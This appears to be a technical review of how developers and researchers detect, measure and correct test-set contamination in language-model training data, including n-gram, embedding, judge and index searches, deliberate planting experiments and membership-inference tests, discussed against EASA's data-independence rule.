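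Our question has 21 words (counting "25 °C" as two), so it contains nine runs of 13 words. The 13-word rule finds the exact copy. It misses the paraphrase, which shares at most three consecutive words with the original, and the translation, which shares only "25 °C". Changing one word can also defeat it, because all nine runs contain "feet" and a copy with "ft" instead would match none of them. The 50-character rule would still catch that copy, because the 63 characters after "feet" are unchanged.

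Developers usually clean the text before comparing it. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an open training corpus, describes converting everything to lower case, dropping common words such as "the" and "of", filtering out exam instructions, and ignoring runs that also occur in the benchmark's practice questions. Dropping common words makes the remaining runs more distinctive, but it cuts our question to 11 words, too few for a run of 13. This search cannot find even the exact copy unless the answer options add enough words.

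False alarms occur when a test question shares text with a page that doesn't contain the question. Yang and colleagues show two different group theory questions that match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Matching on shorter runs of text causes more false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for attacks on language models, reports that a rule based on runs of four characters removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows. Its developers replaced the rule with one based on runs of three words.

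Requiring a longer run of matching text produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a contamination rate means little without the run length. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the published analyses of GPT-3's training data and of C4, a web corpus, used different lengths and cannot be compared directly. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks, flags any document that shares one 13-gram with the test data and calls its counts an upper bound on leaked test items. It also acknowledges that the check cannot rule out paraphrases, so the bound applies only to verbatim copies.

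### Scoring partial matches

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models, built a tool called decon for *Olmo 3* (2025). It scores how much of a test question a page contains, as follows:

1. The tool divides each test item into a question, an answer and, for reading tests, a passage. It indexes their runs of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
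2. It samples runs from each training document at regular intervals. Nearly all of them match nothing, so it moves through the corpus quickly.
3. When a run matches, the tool reads outwards in both directions and collects further matches. It drops a candidate question after 11 misses.
4. It adds up the matching runs, giving rare ones more weight, and divides by the total for the whole question.
5. It combines this overlap with any match on the answer nearby. For items without a passage, the question counts for 75% and the answer for 25%, with adjustments for length. Short items have to match more closely than long ones.
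6. If the score passes a threshold, the developer removes the document.

The Institute of Foundation Models adapted decon for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models. It lengthened the runs from five tokens to eight and set the threshold at 0.85. If every word is one token and all runs count equally, our question has 14 runs of eight, and "ft" prevents eight of them from matching. The overlap falls from 71% with runs of five to 43%, and the score would be well below 0.85 even if the answer matched perfectly.

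Software errors can also make a search miss test questions. The first version of decon missed SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing mistake, and it handled another reading test, DROP, incorrectly. The Allen Institute noticed and fixed both errors. A broken search can report zero matches, just as a search of a clean corpus does, which is another reason to test the tool on planted copies.

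### What paraphrases can do to a score

Yang and colleagues tested whether the copies that word matching misses are harmful. They had a strong language model rewrite each question in three benchmarks, ran a contamination check on the result, and asked for another version if the check still found a match. They then fine-tuned small open models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals. These are the results for the models with 13 billion parameters:

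| Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the smaller model's MMLU score to 80.9%, so contamination carries over between human languages. The effect was weaker between programming languages, where training on HumanEval solutions rewritten in C gave a score of 48.2%.

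The experiment tested paraphrases under extreme conditions. The MMLU models went through the rewritten test set 16 times and saw little else during that training, whereas a stray paraphrase in a corpus of trillions of tokens may occur once. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because on MMLU and GSM-8K the original models got five worked examples with each question and the retrained ones got none. But that difference can't explain a 31-point gain on MMLU, and a search for matching 10-word sequences flags none of the training data.

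### Matching meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search with embeddings, a developer computes one for every test question and every piece of training text, and flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. This can find the paraphrase of our question, but it can find the translation only if the embedding model handles both languages.

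Yang and colleagues tested how well search methods detect rewritten questions from three MMLU subjects. For each subject, they prepared 100 pairs of a question and its rewritten version, and 100 random pairs. They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged pairs that match). A perfect score is 1. The 10-word search scored 0 on every set of paraphrases and translations. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English paraphrases but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A multilingual model did well on the translations but scored 0.11 on paraphrased US history questions.

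These uneven results come largely from the similarity threshold, because questions resemble one another more in some subjects than in others. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) instead searches for exact copies and eight-word runs, then keeps pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 as possible paraphrases.

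Embeddings also take a lot of storage at scale. K2-Horizon's smaller models were trained on 22 trillion tokens, which would make 44 billion embeddings if cut into pieces of 500 tokens. At 384 numbers each, a small size, the embeddings would fill about 68 terabytes. A search could also easily miss a 21-word question in a piece that long. This is probably why developers mostly use embeddings on the much smaller post-training data.

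### A language model as judge

Yang and colleagues' own method uses embeddings only to make a shortlist. For each test question, it retrieves the most similar training texts and asks a strong model, such as GPT-4, whether each is the same question. On the MMLU paraphrases and translations, it had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.99 with no false alarms, which implies recall of about 89% to 98%.

That recall is for pairs the researchers had already put together. In a real search, the judge can recognise the right page only if it is on the shortlist. If the embedding step retrieves 80% of the copies and the judge recognises 90% of those, the search finds 72%.

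Yang and colleagues ran their method on real training data and found rewritten versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic data set generated by an OpenAI model. They found 31 in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code. One of the CodeAlpaca matches asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. That is a common beginners' exercise, so it may not have been copied from HumanEval. But the test problem still isn't independent, because it is in the training data either way.

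NVIDIA uses the same two-step design in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), but with finer categories. The judge classifies a pair as contamination if it is a direct copy, a paraphrase, answer leakage or method leakage, and as benign if the two texts share only a style. Our forum reply contains both the answer and the method, so a judge with these categories could flag it even though a judge asked only whether two texts are the same question would not. NVIDIA tested the pipeline on over 10,000 variants of questions from two benchmarks, generated using 13 kinds of alteration.

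The shortlist makes it practical to use a judge by reducing the number of pairs to check. Nemotron's figures imply roughly 23 million training samples and 30,000 test questions, which would make about 690 billion pairs without a shortlist.

*What Should We Remove?* (2026) compares the precision and recall of eight policies for cleaning reinforcement-learning tasks whose answers a program can check. On data not used for tuning, one policy reached the target of 90% precision while keeping recall above 90%. It accepts the clearest matches automatically and has a language model decide the ambiguous ones case by case. Adjusting a single similarity threshold did not achieve this. However, the study measures recall only within a pool of candidate pairs, so it does not count copies that never entered the pool, and recall over a whole corpus could be lower. The policy also missed the precision target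 on the calibration data.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in every file of their test. BIG-bench, for example, has one. Developers can search for the code and drop any document that contains it. This search takes the least computation because one string covers thousands of questions. False alarms are rare because a random code almost never occurs by accident, and the few that occur are pages that discuss the code.

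A canary protects only copies that include it. It is lost when someone posts a single question on a forum, translates it or converts the file to another format. Text older than the benchmark has no canary either. If the exam board put our question online years earlier, that page contains the same question and answer without the canary. Finding no canary therefore suggests that the benchmark's own files stayed out of the corpus, but its questions may still be there.

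### Searching an index of the whole corpus

The methods described so far scan the corpus once for a fixed list of questions, so each new benchmark requires another scan. An index lets anyone look up a phrase without rescanning the text.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a commercial search engine to look for 82 test data sets in four corpora. Its index covered 35 terabytes of text and was about twice the size of that text. A later system, infini-gram, indexed 12 terabytes, but its index was six times the size of the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by using a compressed data structure common in bioinformatics. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, would take 1,200 machine-days. Once the text is indexed, counting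 the occurrences of a 1,000-character string takes 8 to 25 seconds.

Xu and colleagues take the 50-character string starting at each word of a test question and calculate the share of these strings that occur in the corpus. They call the question clean below 20%, dirty at 80% or above, and suspicious in between. Our question yields 13 such strings. All 13 match the exact copy, which makes the question dirty, but only four (31%) match the copy with "ft", which makes it suspicious. The search is also case-sensitive.

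By this test, 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus, and 83% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was clean in the older corpora, but 0.9% of its questions were dirty in a crawl from January 2025. Three of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition were dirty in the same crawl.

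Xu and colleagues searched for the passage when checking reading tests, so their 40% figure for SQuAD does not show that 40% of the questions leaked. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in most web corpora. A model that has read the passage still has some advantage. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) similarly reports that matches for three benchmarks came from shared passages and did not reveal answers.

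An index can also help find the forum reply. Infini-gram can search efficiently for several phrases in the same document, which its compressed successor does poorly. A search for "density altitude" together with "7,400" would return many pages that somebody would have to read, but the reply would be among them if the thread's title mentions density altitude.

The table shows what each method would probably do with the four pages.

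| Method | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Translation | Solution without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-word run | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 50-character string | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Embeddings | Found | Usually found | Found by some multilingual models | Hard to tell from any page on the subject |
| Embeddings and a judge | Found | Usually found | Found if the shortlist includes it | Found only if answers and methods count |
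| Canary string | Found only if the code came with it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Exact-match index | Found | Missed | Missed | Found only with a search for several phrases |

Translation has also hidden overlap in a real search. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers measured how much their training data overlapped with a Russian test of attacks on language models and with its English translation. The overlap was 27.1% for the Russian version and 0.07% for the English one. An assessor who saw only the English figure would have concluded that the test was uncontaminated.

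Developers who translate their own data can avoid some of this by searching for test questions before translating. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, removed matches from the English source before translation. The order matters for the same reason that an aviation engineer should split pictures into training and test sets before rotating or flipping them.

### Removing documents or removing questions

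After a search finds a leak, the developer can remove the matching document from the training corpus or remove the question from the test. *What's In My Big Data?* recommends cleaning the corpus while it is being built, and dropping affected test sets if the model already exists.

Removing training documents leaves the benchmark intact, so scores stay comparable with other models. But the developer has to do it before training and know which benchmarks matter. The Institute of Foundation Models scanned K2-Horizon's data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so the training data may still contain questions from the others. The cleaning may not fully cover the 18 either. The institute's list of 27 cleaned entries includes the 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but not the 2026 exam, on which K2-Horizon reports 92.5% for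 its largest model. Much of the training data may be older than the 2026 competition, which would make the omission harmless, but the search does not establish this.

Dropping contaminated questions from a test takes little effort and can be done after training, but developers who drop different questions end up with different tests. The dropped questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, which could make the remaining test less representative. Dropping questions also widens the margin of error, which under Hoeffding's inequality is already about 25 percentage points for a 30-question test.

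Two studies removed benchmark text from the training corpus and retrained to see whether scores changed. *DataComp-LM* (2024) deleted MMLU and HellaSwag questions and options from the pages that contained them and trained a new seven-billion-parameter model. Its scores did not fall. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* first re-scored its models without the flagged questions, then removed every training row that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark (0.13% of 630 million rows) and retrained. The improvement from its new method of selecting training data remained.

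These results make it unlikely that verbatim copies explain the scores. The Lexical Imprint goes further by arguing that a model whose training pool has no benchmark overlap "cannot have memorized the items". This is true only if "no overlap" means no copies of any kind, and the paper's search would have missed the version of our question with "ft".

### What developers report, and for which data

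Developers train models in several stages, and searching the data from one stage does not cover the others. The statements from 2025 and 2026 differ as much in which data they cover as in method. *FLUX* (2026), a report on a pretraining corpus, and *Tmax* (2026), on training agents to use a computer terminal, describe narrower searches.

| Report | Data searched | Rule for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
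| Olmo 3 | Midtraining and long-context data | Weighted overlap (decon) | Complete test and validation sets found in some sources |
| K2-Horizon | All training data | Weighted overlap of at least 0.85 | 88,625 documents removed, with two sources unfinished |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Judge finds severe contamination | 20,671 samples removed (0.09%) |
| FLUX | Raw pretraining data, about 60 billion tokens | Exact or near-exact overlap (decon) | 243 documents flagged for removal |
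| Tmax | Descriptions of terminal tasks | Any shared run of 13 tokens | No overlap with two benchmarks |

Olmo 3's row omits its main pretraining corpus because the Allen Institute concentrated on two later stages: midtraining, a short stage on selected data after pretraining, and the stage that teaches the model to handle long texts. It cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. For the smaller model, those two stages contain 150 billion tokens, while pretraining contains 5.93 trillion, nearly 40 times as many. The choice is sensible if the aim is to limit inflated scores, but it would not satisfy a rule that forbids any shared data, because most of the training text was not searched.

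Where the Allen Institute did search, much of the contamination was obvious. Flan, an older collection of training tasks, is built from benchmarks and included whole validation sets. The institute trained two versions of the model, one with the matches and one without. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and a mathematics test were noticeably lower without them, but this may be partly because the institute also removed the benchmarks' training questions (more than 60,000 for DROP alone), which left the model with less practice. GSM-8K had leaked completely, yet the cleaned model did better on it. Marin 32B's developers reported the same effect in their own open model and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked copies and the test.

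Post-training data deserve at least as much attention as pretraining data. In K2-Horizon, the contamination rate was highest in the fine-tuning data with worked reasoning (0.026% of documents), followed by synthetic pretraining text (0.017%). Nemotron's search found 5,878 reinforcement-learning samples to remove. Tmax compares only task descriptions, so it would not detect a training task that rewords a test problem but has the same solution.

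These low percentages are shares of the training data, but the effect on a benchmark score depends on the share of test questions that appear in that data. In Nemotron, 0.09% of samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions. In K2-Horizon, about 87% of the removed matches had a match score of 0.95 or higher, so they were near-exact copies. Either people mostly copy benchmarks word for word, or the tool mostly detects the copies that are word for word. Without a measured recall, we can't tell which explanation is right, and the share still hidden in the data (calculated from f and r above) is unknown.

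Outsiders can do some of this checking when the training data are public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) needed documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's previous model. It searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the released pretraining and midtraining data for shared passages of 40 words or more and found 156 candidate documents that overlapped. The paper notes that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute has also published decon with its settings, so anyone can repeat the search with a stricter rule. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not confirm its report that the data contained 25% of HumanEval, or look for overlaps its search had missed.

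### Judged against "no common data point"

EASA's rule against common data points (DM-07-5) is easy to check for a camera system, because each data point is an image. In a pretraining corpus, each data point is a document, which might be a forum thread of 40 posts with a test question in the middle. No document is identical to a test question, so comparing whole documents with test questions would find no common data even if the corpus contained the entire benchmark.

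The developer therefore has to decide what counts as a shared data point, and that choice can reverse the result. Xu and colleagues classify a question as dirty if at least 80% of its strings occur in the corpus. In the Pile, a public corpus, they found no dirty questions from HumanEval, HellaSwag (a test of sentence completion) or BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks). *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports substantial contamination of the same three benchmarks in the same corpus. It chooses the measure and threshold for each benchmark according to how well the questions they flag account for higher scores.

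The second approach is attractive because it links the definition to consequences, but it can still give odd results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its models, used it and estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of search queries, was contaminated with virtually no effect on the score. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, overlap of eight-word runs flagged so many questions that Meta could not estimate the effect. A developer could produce a clean report by choosing the matching rule after seeing the results. EASA's requirement that applicants write down the level of independence before collecting data would prevent this if the DQRs also specified the matching rule, the data to search and the minimum recall on planted copies.

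With those in place, a clean search would be good evidence for the first half of EASA's definition, the absence of common data. It would show that copies of the specified kinds are rare in the data the developer searched. FLUX claims more when it calls its inputs "contamination-free" after a search for exact and near-exact matches.

These methods largely cannot check the second half, statistical independence. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute generated 100 new problems from each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and wrote solutions to them. These gave the largest gains per token of any mathematical data it tried, which the institute finds unsurprising because it had made them to raise the MATH score. The problems are new, so a search for copies is unlikely to flag them. Whether they count as legitimate practice or as the equivalent of the shuffled frames of a landing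 video depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

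## Experiments that put test questions into training on purpose

A corpus search can estimate how many test questions leaked into the training data, but the effect on the score also depends on how well the model answers the leaked questions (m in the formula above), which a search can't measure. A model may have read a question once among trillions of tokens and retained nothing from it. To measure the effect, researchers deliberately add test questions to the training data and see how much the score rises.

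### Why researchers plant the questions themselves

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the MMLU questions that a search found in its training corpus, and 60% of the rest. The leak may explain the 20-point difference, but the leaked questions may also be easier, because people tend to copy well-known questions on popular subjects. Isolating the leak's effect requires comparing the model with the same model trained without the leaked questions, which normally doesn't exist. A different model can't replace it, because the two would also differ in size, data and training.

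In a planted experiment, researchers train two models in the same way, except that one model's training data include some test questions. They choose at random which questions to plant and how many copies of each, so the planted questions are on average as hard as the others. Any difference in score beyond chance is then an effect of the leak. DataComp-LM reversed this design by removing leaked text and retraining, which measures only the effect of the copies that the search found.

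The early study *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters from scratch, with test questions repeatedly leaked into the training data. It concluded that the word-matching rules in developers' reports do not accurately identify true contamination. Three later studies went further.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data. They planted some questions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times and left out another 10,000, so they could compare planted and unplanted questions within the same model. They also planted questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute.

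In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted translation tests in training data. They trained clean models of one and eight billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. For each of 42 kinds of leak, they added the leak and continued training from a saved copy of the clean model, which cut the computation by more than half.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of models with one and eight billion parameters, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each test question to be planted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts and dropped any short test question that was already in the corpus. The planted text, which also included book passages and invented biographies, made up 0.016% of the larger corpus.

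A higher score after planting could reflect real learning, since good translations are good training material. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested their models on the next year's translation test, which they had not planted. On the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation, scores rose by up to 26 points more on the planted test than on the new one. Bordt and colleagues found even less real learning. A model that scored over 97% on its planted questions scored 42.2% on the unplanted ones, while a model trained without any planted questions scored 41.9%.

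### How the gain depends on copies and size

Bordt and colleagues measure training length against the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table shows accuracy for models trained to exactly that length, with the copies scattered at random through training.

| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
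|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

(The paper's description of its method gives 36 copies where its results give 32.)

More copies raise the score in every row. Four copies of the test questions raised the largest model's accuracy by 15.6 points and the smallest model's by 5.9, even though their share of the training data was about 13 times smaller for the largest model, which trained on about 32 billion tokens against about 2.5 billion for the smallest. The larger corpus did not weaken the effect of the leaked questions, because the model was larger too.

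For a given model size, a larger corpus dilutes the contamination. Twelve copies gave the 124-million-parameter model an 18-point gain at twice the Chinchilla length and no detectable gain at 15 times that length. Similarly, at a given number of copies, the eight-billion-parameter Hubble model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. With the corpus fixed, the larger models memorised more. In Kocyigit and colleagues' study, complete leaks raised the larger model's BLEU score by up to 30 points, and on average by 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's. Part of that gap may come from training length, because the 325-billion-token corpus is about 16 times the Chinchilla length for the smaller model and only twice for the larger.

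Kocyigit and colleagues also tried planting the source sentences alone and the translations alone. These partial leaks had small, inconsistent effects, which suggests that a question without its answer usually does little harm.

A single copy of a test question in the training data can have some effect on a model's score. The eight-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens did better on three benchmarks when its training data included each planted question once. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points at the Chinchilla-optimal training length. They didn't test this in their main experiments because such effects are about as large as their margin of error.

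### Which questions leak

The formula for inflation assumed that leaked questions are as hard as the rest. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the largest Hubble pair to see what happens when the difficulty differs. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked, and compared the contaminated and clean models' scores on each test.

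When questions leaked at random, the typical error was 1.8 points for one copy, 6.4 for 16 copies, and 13.1 for 64 or 256 copies. When only questions that the clean model found easy had leaked, 64 or 256 copies gave an error of 0.5 points, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. When only hard questions had leaked, the error was 29.2 points. Since 30% of the test had leaked, the model must have gone from wrong to right on nearly every leaked question.

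### The argument that small leaks are harmless

Bordt and colleagues argue that a few copies of a question probably make no difference in many long training runs. Each time a model trains on a question, its parameters shift slightly towards the right answer. Later training on other text shifts them again, and the first change fades until, after enough new text, it is too small to measure.

One experiment planted test questions in the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, only between one and two Chinchilla lengths. After one further length, the model still did better on all the planted questions. After five further lengths, the gain had disappeared, even for questions planted 144 times. In OLMo-7B, planting four copies of each question raised accuracy on four benchmarks by 17 points on average. After about 25,000 more training steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Accuracy was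 back to normal on two benchmarks and still about 2 points too high on the other two.

One cause is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ is the weight decay, an update made at step s keeps only this share of its direct effect at step t:

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ)

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each factor is 0.99999, so about 37% of the update remains after 100,000 steps and 5% after 300,000. In the experiments, the models forgot questions faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a cautious guide to larger runs. They conclude that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10%.

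The experiment on OLMo-7B is good evidence that a few early copies of test questions do little harm to a small model with a long training run, in this case 17.5 times its Chinchilla length. This evidence is weaker in the following cases.

Developers usually shuffle their data, so copies of a leaked question turn up throughout the training run. Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread copies produced the largest gains, larger even than copies near the end. Kocyigit and colleagues found that evenly spread copies also tended to give the highest final score in translation. In one of their runs, a block of 100 copies raised the BLEU score by about 70 points at first, but only about 40 points of that gain remained after 100,000 more steps.

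All three studies found that early copies have the least effect on the finished model. In Hubble's timing experiments, one-billion-parameter models retained nothing from texts planted only in the first quarter of training. They memorised texts planted only in the last quarter better than evenly spread ones, which conflicts with the other two studies. If evenly spread copies matter most, the Allen Institute searched the wrong data when it checked Olmo 3's later training stages, since such copies are mostly in the pretraining corpus.

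Bordt and colleagues saw complete forgetting of leaked test questions only after training on clean text for five more Chinchilla lengths. Llama 3 405B's entire training run was about 15 trillion tokens, less than two Chinchilla lengths. Bordt and colleagues also found that a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needs about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same leak. OLMo-7B needed roughly 100 billion tokens to lose 87% of its gain from a leak, so Llama 3 405B, which is 59 times larger, would need about 6 trillion, or 40% of its training. This is a long extrapolation from two small models, but it suggests that a leak in the last 40% of such a run would still affect the score.

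### Leaks through paraphrase and translation

Most of these experiments planted exact copies of test questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues also trained Hubble models on rewritten MMLU questions, and those models scored no better than chance on the originals. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' model gained 31 points from fine-tuning on rewritten questions. The Hubble models were probably too weak to use a paraphrase, which a stronger model can recognise as the same question. They had trained on only 100 billion tokens, and their clean counterparts scored 28% and 25% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Bordt and colleagues left out paraphrases for a similar reason, expecting their small models to understate the effect.

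If so, experiments that plant test questions in small models' training data underestimate how much paraphrases help frontier models. The results for biographies are consistent with this. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten biographies was better at picking out a person's details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many copies.

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) took models with about seven billion parameters and continued their pretraining on translated multiple-choice benchmarks. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), this improved performance on the English originals, and conventional detectors missed the contamination. The 2024 study introduced each benchmark and language separately, so it doesn't show how much a few stray translations in a mixed corpus would matter.

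A model also has to know something of a language before it can learn from leaked test questions in it. Kocyigit and colleagues added translation tests to their training data for three languages, including Wolof, that were otherwise nearly absent from it, and found no measurable gain.

Planting test questions in training data can also raise scores on questions that were not planted. Hubble includes ELLie, which tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out. Clean models scored near zero, while contaminated models scored over 50% even on questions with no planted copies. Wei, Godbole and colleagues traced this to questions that shared a first sentence, some of which they had planted and others not. Their duplicate check missed these matches because the second sentences differed. The overlap made ELLie invalid for measuring dilution. The same problem arises when an examiner's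 templates end up on both sides of a split between training and test data.

Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used. One benchmark has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". To be safe, they removed 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, including some that were not duplicates.

A partial leak can also lower a score, though the other benchmarks suggest that this is unusual. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a pronoun refers to, and its questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. Models that had trained on one question of a pair did worse on the other than on questions unrelated to anything they had seen.

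### Leaks in post-training

Test questions can also enter after pretraining, including in updates after a model's release, as *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) points out. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collects reported leaks and lists 14 for models fine-tuned on FLAN data, more than for any other open model. The experiments by Bordt, Kocyigit, Wei and their colleagues, which planted test questions on purpose, cover only pretraining.

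The forgetting argument is weak for leaks in post-training because forgetting takes a lot of new text after the leak. Post-training comes last and uses far less data, which developers may go through several times. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, instead of on new text, the model stopped forgetting before the leak's effect had disappeared.

Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment comes closest to a measurement, but its conditions were extreme. Kocyigit and colleagues note that fine-tuning also uses different learning rates and batch sizes from pretraining, so experiments on one don't predict the other well. For reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key, none of these studies shows how many attempts at a question are equivalent to one copy in the training data, so it would be unwise to assume a leak there is harmless.

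### Could the results support a tolerated overlap?

EASA would allow an "acceptable ratio of common data" for low-criticality applications. Wei, Li and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate such a ratio for the largest Hubble model. Dividing each error by 0.3, the share of the test that leaked, gives the gain on leaked questions. The last column is the share of the test that could leak before the score rose by one point. (These are rough figures, because the published errors include some random variation.)

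| Leaked MMLU questions | Error with 30% leaked | Gain on leaked questions | Tolerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 points | 6 points | 17% |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 points | 21 points | 4.7% |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 points | 44 points | 2.3% |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 points | 97 points | 1.0% |

The tolerable share varies 17-fold for a single benchmark and model. It also varies between benchmarks. For random questions with 64 or 256 copies, it is about 5% on HellaSwag and 1.3% on PopQA, where the model must write the answer instead of choosing it. A ratio of common data that counts only shared questions would therefore be a poor threshold. The applicant would also need to know the number of copies, the difficulty of the leaked questions, and when in training they appeared.

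An applicant who doesn't know these things can assume the worst case, that the model answers every leaked question correctly. Judging by the table, this doesn't seem too pessimistic. The clean model's accuracy on MMLU is about 54%, so the largest possible gain on random questions is about 46 points. With 64 or 256 copies, the gain was 44 points. This worst case does not cover selective leaks of hard questions, for which the tolerable share could be as low as the tolerable score inflation.

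Frontier developers cannot easily train a second, clean model to measure the gain at their scale. The Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU hours for models of at most eight billion parameters. But Bordt and colleagues' method needs only one training run, because it compares planted and unplanted questions within the same model. A developer could write new questions, plant a random half in the main training run, and compare the model's scores on the two halves afterwards.

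Wei, Li and colleagues propose something similar, which they call spiking, to correct contaminated scores. The developer plants texts in known numbers and uses them to calibrate an estimate of p, the probability that the model has seen a given test question, from how probable the model finds its text. A second model helps to estimate q, the probability that the first would have answered correctly without the leak. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question then counts as

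pq + (1 − p)y

A correct answer with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4 counts as 0.46 instead of 1. On MMLU, this correction reduced the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 for heavily repeated random leaks, but only from 29.2 to 15.4 for hard questions. For single copies, it increased the error from 1.8 points to 2.3. Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate p, while estimating q took several hundred.

Planting test questions would breach EASA's rule against common data points, but the developer could plant other text. When there were many copies, Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well for calibrating p as questions from the benchmark itself. A simpler version of the correction, which only gives less weight to suspect questions, then cut the MMLU error from 13.1 to 5.5 points. The Hubble models in this simulation were contaminated only with exact copies of the benchmarks, so the method remains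 untested on paraphrases, translations and post-training leaks, the cases where a tolerated ratio would be hardest to justify.

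## Statistical tests for leaks in a finished model

An assessor who has a finished model but not its training data cannot search that data or plant questions in it. This is true of an airline that buys a ready-made model, and of almost everyone outside the company that trained it. They can still run the model, and with some models they can also see the probability assigned to each token. Statistical tests check those probabilities, or the text the model produces, for signs that the benchmark was in the training data.

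### Guessing from token probabilities

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could be done with commercial image and record classifiers, for records such as a hospital discharge. For a language model, the simplest score is the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) starts from the rule that texts with a lower loss are more likely to have been in the training data.

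But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) describe several corrections. One subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text, another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and a third compares the text with slightly altered copies. The fourth, Min-K%, works as follows:

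1. Run the text through the model and record the probability of each token.
2. Keep only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
3. Average −log p over those tokens. A low average suggests that the model trained on the text.

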